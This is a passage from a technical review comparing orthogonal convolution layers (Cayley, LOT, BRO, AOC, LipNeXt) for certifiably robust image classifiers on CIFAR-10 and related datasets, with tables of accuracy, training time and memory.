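| LOT | with unlabelled | 71.86% | 62.86% | 52.24% | 42.39% |

Adding the extra images raised the certified accuracy of networks with LOT layers by 6.05 points at 108/255, but lowered their clean accuracy by 5.26 points and their certified accuracy at the smallest radius by 1.44. SOC gained 5.97 points at 108/255, so the improvement comes from the extra images and not from the layer. Without the regularizer and the Householder activation, SOC gained 6.97 points and LOT gained 6.40. The abstract reports an improvement from 36.04% to 42.39%, but this compares SOC without the extra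 images to LOT with them.

The drop in clean accuracy makes sense, since the second network also learns the first one's mistakes. The gain at large radii is harder to explain. Perhaps a 1-Lipschitz network can fit labels from another 1-Lipschitz network with larger margins than it can fit human labels, which sometimes assign very similar images to different classes.

The paper supports the method with a theorem for two-class tasks, which bounds the second network's error by 4/(c − 1) times the first network's error, plus a term for images that lie close to another class. The number c describes how much a small set of images grows when we add all their neighbours, and it can't exceed 1/a, where a is the first network's error rate on its worst class. For the bound to fall below the first network's error, c must be greater than 5, so the error rate on every class must be below 20%. The supervised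 LOT network misclassifies 22.88% of the test images, so its error rate on the worst class must be above 20%. Even if the theorem applied to CIFAR-10's ten classes, it wouldn't predict an improvement here.

Extra data doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. The *Technical Appendix* to the comparison by Prach and colleagues lists a later LOT network trained with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The network has about 5 million parameters and reached 81.4% clean accuracy and 69.1% certified accuracy at 36/255.

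### Why the two papers' results are hard to compare

The best LOT network certified 3.36 points more than the best Cayley network, but the two also differed in size, training setup, activation and edge handling. According to the *Technical Appendix*, the standard KWLarge has about 2 million parameters and LipConvnet-25 with LOT has about 27 million. Trockman and Kolter used the hinge loss, the MaxMin activation and the Adam optimizer. *LOT* used cross-entropy with the certificate regularizer, the Householder activation and stochastic gradient descent with momentum. LOT also padded its images, while the Cayley layer wrapped them around at the edges. With circular edges and without the two added techniques, LOT certified 61.15% in LipConvnet-20, almost the same as the best Cayley network.

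### Equal training time

Prach and colleagues removed most of these differences by training every layer type in the same architecture, with the same loss and optimizer. The network starts with a 1 by 1 convolution, followed by five blocks of five convolutions. At the end of each block, the network keeps half the channels and applies invertible downsampling, so the next block has twice as many channels.

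They limited training time instead of the number of epochs. For each layer and model size, they measured the time per epoch on an 80 GB Nvidia A100 and calculated how many epochs would fit into two, ten or 24 hours. They chose the learning rate and weight decay from 16 random combinations, using two-hour runs and a separate validation set.

The table gives the results for the two Fourier layers on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at 36/255. The time per epoch is two hours divided by the number of epochs in that time. The memory figures are estimates from the formulas in the *Technical Appendix*, assuming eight bytes per complex number. They cover only the intermediate results for the weights and leave out LOT's padding.

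| Parameters | Layer | Seconds per epoch | Memory for weights | Certified, 2 hours | Certified, 10 hours | Certified, 24 hours | Clean, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | Cayley | 20 | 0.08 GB | 57.2% | 59.4% | 59.5% | 73.1% |
| 1.6 million | LOT | 32 | 2.2 GB | 59.6% | 62.7% | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| 6.3 million | Cayley | 34 | 0.3 GB | 58.1% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 74.2% |
| 6.3 million | LOT | 106 | 9 GB | 56.4% | 62.3% | 64.6% | 76.6% |
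| 25 million | Cayley | 103 | 1.3 GB | 55.8% | 60.2% | 61.0% | 74.4% |
| 25 million | LOT | 655 | 35 GB | 45.7% | 54.7% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| 100 million | Cayley | 424 | 5 GB | 45.9% | 57.0% | 60.1% | 73.6% |

LOT's largest model did not fit into memory with ten Newton steps. The formula gives about 140 gigabytes for its weights alone. Prach and colleagues got the model to fit with two steps, but its accuracy was so far below that of the other layers that they left it out of their tables.

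LOT does better than the Cayley layer in the smallest network at every time limit. With 6.3 million parameters, it trails after two hours but leads by 2.3 points after ten and 3.5 after 24. With 25 million, it trails at every time limit because it completes only about 130 epochs in 24 hours, compared with 840 for the Cayley layer. At this size, the two-hour runs used to choose LOT's learning rate lasted only 11 epochs, which may also have put it at a disadvantage.

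At 6.3 million parameters, one of the smaller sizes, LOT reached 62.3% certified accuracy after about 340 epochs, while the Cayley layer reached 61.1% after about 2,570. Longer training alone therefore doesn't explain LOT's advantage. Larger models didn't help the Cayley layer, whose best result after 24 hours came from the second-smallest network.

### Why does LOT do better in the smaller networks?

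Prach and colleagues suggest that a layer's accuracy depends mainly on how easily it can act as the identity. MaxMin preserves the length of each input but can shrink the distance between different inputs. For example, it turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0). A second MaxMin changes nothing if the layer before it is the identity, because the pairs are already in order. If that layer rotates the channels, the second MaxMin can shrink distances further, leaving smaller differences between the final scores. LOT initializes most layers to the identity, while the standard Cayley initialization does not.

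This would be a difference in initialization rather than in what the layers can represent, because the Cayley layer becomes the identity when its weights are zero. Starting it with very small weights would test the explanation directly, but the comparison did not include that test.

A version of the experiment with only 1 by 1 kernels points to the handling of image edges as another cause of LOT's advantage. These kernels don't mix neighbouring pixels, so wrapping around or padding makes no difference. After 24 hours, LOT led by 1.1 points at the smallest width, 54.9% to 53.8%, and the two layers tied at 54.5% at the next. With 3 by 3 kernels, LOT led by 3.9 and 3.5 points at these widths. If starting near the identity were the main reason for LOT's advantage, it should have helped with 1 by 1 kernels too.

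Most of the advantage may therefore come from how the layers handle larger kernels. Padding is a likely explanation, since it raised LOT's certified accuracy by more than two points in LipConvnet-20. Prach and colleagues built on the code published with the original papers, so their LOT layers probably used padding too. The evidence is limited, because the tables give one result per setting and all the networks with 1 by 1 kernels performed poorly.

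In their 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues still recommended the 2024 comparison. They deliberately gave no ranking of their own, because the best layer depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the radius. Brau also worked on the 2024 comparison, so the recommendation is not an independent check of its results.

### Does orthogonality matter, or only the Lipschitz constant?

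Trockman and Kolter suggested that control over the Lipschitz constant might matter more than orthogonality, because when they varied the bound on it for each layer, the four best methods gave surprisingly similar results. Two of those methods were versions of RKO, which is not orthogonal. But if lowering the bound is equivalent to raising the target margin, this experiment mainly shows that the loss matters. Two layers can look different at one target margin merely because they balance clean accuracy and robustness differently.

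Bounding the Lipschitz constant isn't enough to ensure high accuracy. OSSN has the same bound of 1 as the Cayley layer, but its clean and certified accuracies were both more than three points lower, probably because it shrinks singular values. RKO also shrinks some directions, but it lost much less accuracy.

The later results also suggest that layers can depart from exact orthogonality without losing accuracy. LOT's padding and averaging both discard part of the signal, yet both accompanied higher certified accuracy. The *Technical Appendix* reports no sign of vanishing gradients for three layers that only bound the Lipschitz constant (AOL, CPL and SLL), but severe vanishing for a fourth, Sandwich.

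The LipConvnet results don't show whether orthogonality helps more in deeper networks, because LOT and SOC both use orthogonal convolutions and only SOC got much worse with depth. The LOT networks that still performed well at 40 layers also used averaging and cropping, so they didn't preserve length perfectly.

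## Can the full matrix inverse at every frequency be avoided?

Newer layers avoid inverting the full matrix at every frequency by inverting a smaller matrix, building short orthogonal kernels without the Fourier transform, or training orthogonal matrices directly. All of them can represent fewer orthogonal convolutions than LOT can in principle. Networks built with them certify far more CIFAR-10 images than the Cayley and LOT networks of 2021 and 2022, but most of the gain comes from extra training images and changes to the rest of the network.

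### A smaller inverse at each frequency

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced the block reflector orthogonal layer (BRO). It keeps the Fourier transform but uses a different formula at each frequency:

W = I − 2V(V*V)⁻¹V*.

For a layer with c input and c output channels, V has c rows and r columns, where r is smaller than c, so the layer only inverts an r by r matrix. With 64 channels and r = 8, this is an 8 by 8 matrix, while the Cayley layer inverts a 64 by 64 one.

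To see why W is unitary, let P = V(V*V)⁻¹V*. This matrix projects onto the space spanned by the columns of V, so P² = P = P*, and

W*W = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

W reverses the sign of every vector in that space and leaves perpendicular vectors alone. For example, take two channels and let V be the single column (1, e^{−iω}), where ω = 2πu/n. Then V*V = 2 and

W = (0, −e^{iω}; −e^{−iω}, 0).

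This layer swaps the two channels, reverses their signs, and shifts the first channel right by one position and the second left by one position.

The formula requires the columns of V to be linearly independent, since otherwise V*V has no inverse. The Cayley transform has no such condition.

### Which convolutions does BRO exclude?

At every frequency, r of W's c eigenvalues are −1 and the other c − r are +1, whereas a general unitary matrix can have eigenvalues anywhere on the unit circle. A BRO layer can't shift a whole image one position to the right, because applying the layer twice returns the original input, and a second shift would not undo the first. With equal numbers of input and output channels, the BRO and Cayley layers have no convolution in common, because BRO always produces the eigenvalue −1 and the Cayley transform never does.

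W depends only on the space that the columns of V span. Specifying an r-dimensional subspace of ℂᶜ takes 2r(c − r) real parameters, while specifying a c × c unitary matrix takes c². BRO therefore has half as many degrees of freedom per frequency as a full unitary matrix at r = c/2, and 22% as many at r = c/8.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal convolution, but they found that deep networks of these layers performed about as well as networks using LOT or SOC.

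### What does BRO save?

The BRO paper counts n²c²r operations for the work on the weights, compared with n²c³ for the Cayley layer. The inverse itself shrinks much more, but the layer still has to compute the full c by c matrix W. BRO also pads images less than LOT does. With a 3 by 3 kernel, BRO pads an 8 by 8 image to 10 by 10, while LOT pads it to 14 by 14, so BRO has roughly half as many frequencies to process.

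Lai and colleagues timed LipConvnet-10 on CIFAR-100 with r = c/8. The table shows how long LOT and SOC took relative to BRO.

| Initial channels | LOT, training | SOC, training | LOT, evaluation | SOC, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.0 times | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 5.9 times |
| 48 | 4.1 times | 1.0 times | 2.7 times | 7.9 times |
| 64 | 4.7 times | 0.8 times | 3.6 times | 7.8 times |

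On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, LOT ran out of memory at 48 and 64 channels, while BRO and SOC did not.

The memory comparison with the Cayley layer is less clear. The paper estimates that the weights take 2n²c² entries for BRO and 1.5n²c² for Cayley, yet twelve BRO layers fitted into memory, while the Cayley network had to be cut to six. The estimate treats all four of BRO's stored matrices as c by c, although three are smaller. With r = c/2, the four actually add up to about 1.1n²c² entries. This is a quarter less than for Cayley, but it still doesn't fully explain why the Cayley network needed the cut.

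BRO also avoids LOT's Newton iteration, which Lai and colleagues found unreliable. In an orthogonal layer, every frequency matrix has a condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value) of 1. When they initialized LOT with random weights instead of the identity, the condition number stayed well above 1 even after 50 Newton steps, five times the usual number. It was similarly far from 1 after a few epochs of training.

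In exact arithmetic, 50 steps can multiply a small singular value by more than 600 million, so rounding is a more likely cause than slow convergence. The high measured ratio means that these layers were not orthogonal, but they did not necessarily stretch any input, because a singular value far below 1 can also produce a high ratio.

### How much accuracy comes from the BRO layer?

Lai and colleagues compared several types of layer in LiResNet, an earlier residual network. By default, LiResNet uses ordinary convolutions and a training penalty that limits their Lipschitz constants. Every version used the same loss and the same 4 million extra images from a diffusion model. These are the CIFAR-10 results.

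| Layer | Convolutional layers in the main part | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 million | 85.7% | 76.4% | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| SOC | 12 | 83 million | 86.6% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 54.1% |
| LiResNet's default | 12 | 83 million | 86.7% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
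| BRO | 12 | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |

At the smallest radius, BRO leads Cayley by 0.6 points and LOT by 1.9, but its network has twice as many of these layers as Cayley's and six times as many as LOT's. The table therefore compares the layers within a memory limit, not at equal depth. On CIFAR-100, the Cayley network was slightly ahead of BRO at the two larger radii, even with only six layers.

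LipConvnet-10 gives a fairer comparison between BRO and LOT, because both versions have ten convolutional layers and use the same loss. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 35.4% for BRO and 35.5% for LOT with 32 initial channels, and 36.7% for BRO and 36.1% for LOT with 64. BRO's restricted set of matrices therefore seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all.

The next table separates the layer, the loss and the extra images. BRONet is a version of LiResNet with BRO layers.

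| Network | Loss | Extra images | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | original | none | 69.8% |
| BRONet | original | none | 70.2% |
| BRONet | logit annealing | none | 70.6% |
| LiResNet | original | 4 million | 78.1% |
| LiResNet | logit annealing | 4 million | 78.1% |
| BRONet | logit annealing | 4 million | 78.3% |

Changing the layer adds 0.2 to 0.4 points, while the extra images add about 8. With the same Cayley layer, a new architecture, a new loss and more data raised certified accuracy by more than 16 points, from 61.13% in Trockman and Kolter's best network to 77.7% here.

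Logit annealing is a variant of cross-entropy that subtracts a fixed offset from the correct logit and gives less weight to images that already have large margins. It matters more in smaller networks. In LipConvnet-10 with BRO layers, replacing plain cross-entropy with it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the offset from that of the weighting.

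### Short kernels without a Fourier transform

Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), introduced in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, constructs an explicit k by k kernel and applies it with the standard convolution routine. It extends BCOP, whose basic building block is a kernel with two neighbouring weight matrices, N and I − N. Here N projects onto half of the channel space. The frequency matrix in one direction is

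N + (I − N)e^{−iω}.

This leaves one part of the signal in place and moves the perpendicular part by one position. Neither operation changes lengths, so the matrix is unitary at every frequency, on a grid of any size. BCOP composes k − 1 horizontal blocks, k − 1 vertical blocks and one orthogonal 1 by 1 kernel into a k by k kernel. The number of matrices it orthogonalizes depends on the kernel size but not on the image size.

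To build a k by k kernel with stride s, AOC composes a BCOP kernel of size k + 1 − s with a reshaped kernel (RKO) of size s. Because the RKO kernel's size equals the stride, its patches don't overlap, so orthogonalizing the reshaped kernel makes the strided convolution orthogonal. For a 3 by 3 kernel with a stride of 2, both the BCOP and RKO kernels are 2 by 2.

The number of channels between the two pieces also matters. If one piece preserves only the lengths of inputs and the other only the lengths of gradients, their composition is generally not semi-orthogonal. AOC avoids this by setting the number of intermediate channels to the larger of c_in and c_out/s², rounded down.

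AOC also supports three other common operations:

- **Grouped convolutions** process separate groups of channels independently. They are orthogonal exactly when the kernel for each group is, and BCOP needs at least two channels per group.
- **Dilated convolutions** leave gaps between the kernel's weights. They remain orthogonal if the wrap-around is adjusted to the gaps.
- **Transposed convolutions** can enlarge an image. They use the transpose of an orthogonal convolution's matrix.

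The proofs all assume circular padding, so AOC avoids the Fourier transform but not the wrap-around.

### What does AOC cost, and how accurate is it?

The paper timed several layers in ResNet-34, a standard residual network, on 224 by 224 images in batches of 128.

| Layer | Training time | Training memory | Evaluation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 137 ms | 4.7 GB | 50 ms |
| AOC | 239 ms | 5.3 GB | 53 ms |
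| BCOP | 389 ms | 8.6 GB | 62 ms |
| Cayley | 584 ms | 19.0 GB | 247 ms |
| SOC | 664 ms | 12.8 GB | 429 ms |

The computation AOC does on its weights doesn't grow with batch size, so its extra training time falls from 75% here to 13% with batches of 512. The Cayley layer needs much more computation for large images, because a 224 by 224 grid has 49 times as many frequencies as a 32 by 32 one. The paper acknowledges that other methods may do better on smaller datasets, and it gives no timings for LOT.

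*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* also criticizes the Fourier layers for imitating strides by moving pixels into channels. It estimates that a stride of s makes orthogonalization s⁶ times slower, or 64 times slower for a stride of 2. This estimate is often too high for the Cayley layer. For example, a stride of 2 only doubles the work in a layer that goes from 32 channels to 64.

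On CIFAR-10, an AOC network with 41.3 million parameters reached 74.0% clean accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy at 36/255 without extra data. The original BCOP network, with 2.6 million parameters, reached 58.2% certified accuracy. The paper attributes the gain to scale, since AOC is no more expressive than BCOP. With extra data and LiResNet's training recipe, AOC reached 75.0% certified accuracy, between the 70.1% and 78.1% listed for two versions of LiResNet.

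The training objective had an even larger effect. Another AOC network, trained for accuracy, classified 91.5% of the clean images correctly but certified none at this radius.

The Orthogonium library, from Boissin and colleagues, uses AOC as its default orthogonal convolution. Their paper reports that AOC adds at most 13% to training time with batches of 256, but the AOC paper measured 25% at that size.

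The Householder error that their tests found does not concern the Cayley or LOT convolution. But the tests don't show that these two layers are free of errors, because neither is among the library's main convolutions.

### Training orthogonal matrices directly

The Cayley layer and LOT store an unconstrained kernel and convert it after every update. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, instead store an orthogonal matrix X and update it by

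X ← X · exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient and the learning rate. Its exponential is orthogonal, so X stays orthogonal. When the norm of Δ is below 0.05, LipNeXt approximates the exponential by I + Δ + Δ²/2. It uses one or two more terms for larger updates and the full exponential once the norm reaches 1.

We can check how much this approximation stretches an input. If iθ is an eigenvalue of Δ, the approximation has squared modulus

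(1 − θ²/2)² + θ² = 1 + θ⁴/4.

A norm below 0.05 keeps θ below about 0.035, so one update stretches lengths by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors can accumulate over many updates, so LipNeXt replaces X with its polar factor at the end of each epoch.

LipNeXt has no ordinary convolutions. Each block works as follows.

1. Add a learned number at each pixel, the same for every channel, so that the network can distinguish positions.
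2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, with wrap-around, and leave the rest in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix M.
5. Add a constant to each channel and take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Steps 2 to 4 together are an orthogonal circular convolution, although Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free. The convolution's kernel has five weight matrices arranged in a plus shape. Like BCOP's building block, it shifts part of the channel space and leaves the rest in place. Training only has to keep R and M orthogonal, whatever the number of frequencies.

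LipNeXt justifies its shifts with a theorem that a single-channel circular convolution preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to +1 or −1. This is true for kernels that are short compared with the grid, but not in general. For example, the Cayley transform can produce the kernel (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which preserves all lengths on a grid of four positions. The mistake doesn't affect LipNeXt's certificates, because shifts always preserve length.

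### How much does LipNeXt gain?

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet on CIFAR-10. Both use logit annealing or another margin-based loss, but not the same one.

| Network | Parameters | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
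| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At nearly equal size, LipNeXt leads by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. Its best result, 81.7%, comes from a network more than seven times as large as BRONet. Without extra images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

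They did not train the same network with Cayley or LOT matrices, so we can't tell how much the direct updates contribute. They did test some of the other parts on the network with 256 million parameters and no extra images. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and removing the polar factor at the end of each epoch lowered it to 72.3%.

LOT's padding may help partly because it gives the network information about where the edges are. In the same tests, filling the edges with zeros worked slightly better than wrap-around without the learned position numbers (72.4% to 72.1%), but worse with them (72.6% to 73.2%). Edge information is unlikely to explain all of LOT's gain from padding, which was more than two points.

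Each direct update adds at most five matrix multiplications. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Hu and colleagues list 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, which save time and memory. Hu and colleagues point out that Fourier layers need complex numbers, which common training software doesn't support at such low precision. The Cayley layer and LOT share this limitation.

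### Where do the Cayley and LOT layers still appear?

These four papers from 2025 and 2026 use the Cayley and LOT convolutions as baselines. Lai and colleagues trained networks with both, the AOC paper timed the Cayley layer, and Hu and colleagues cited earlier results for both. Each paper proposes a competing method, so none is neutral evidence on whether the older layers are still worth using.

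Parts of the older methods remain in use. BRO also orthogonalizes at each frequency, and it pads and crops images as LOT does. Orthogonium still offers the Cayley transform for fully connected layers. For sandwich layers, another type of 1-Lipschitz layer, Boissin and colleagues are replacing the Cayley step at each frequency with an AOC kernel to avoid computationally demanding complex-number arithmetic on large images.
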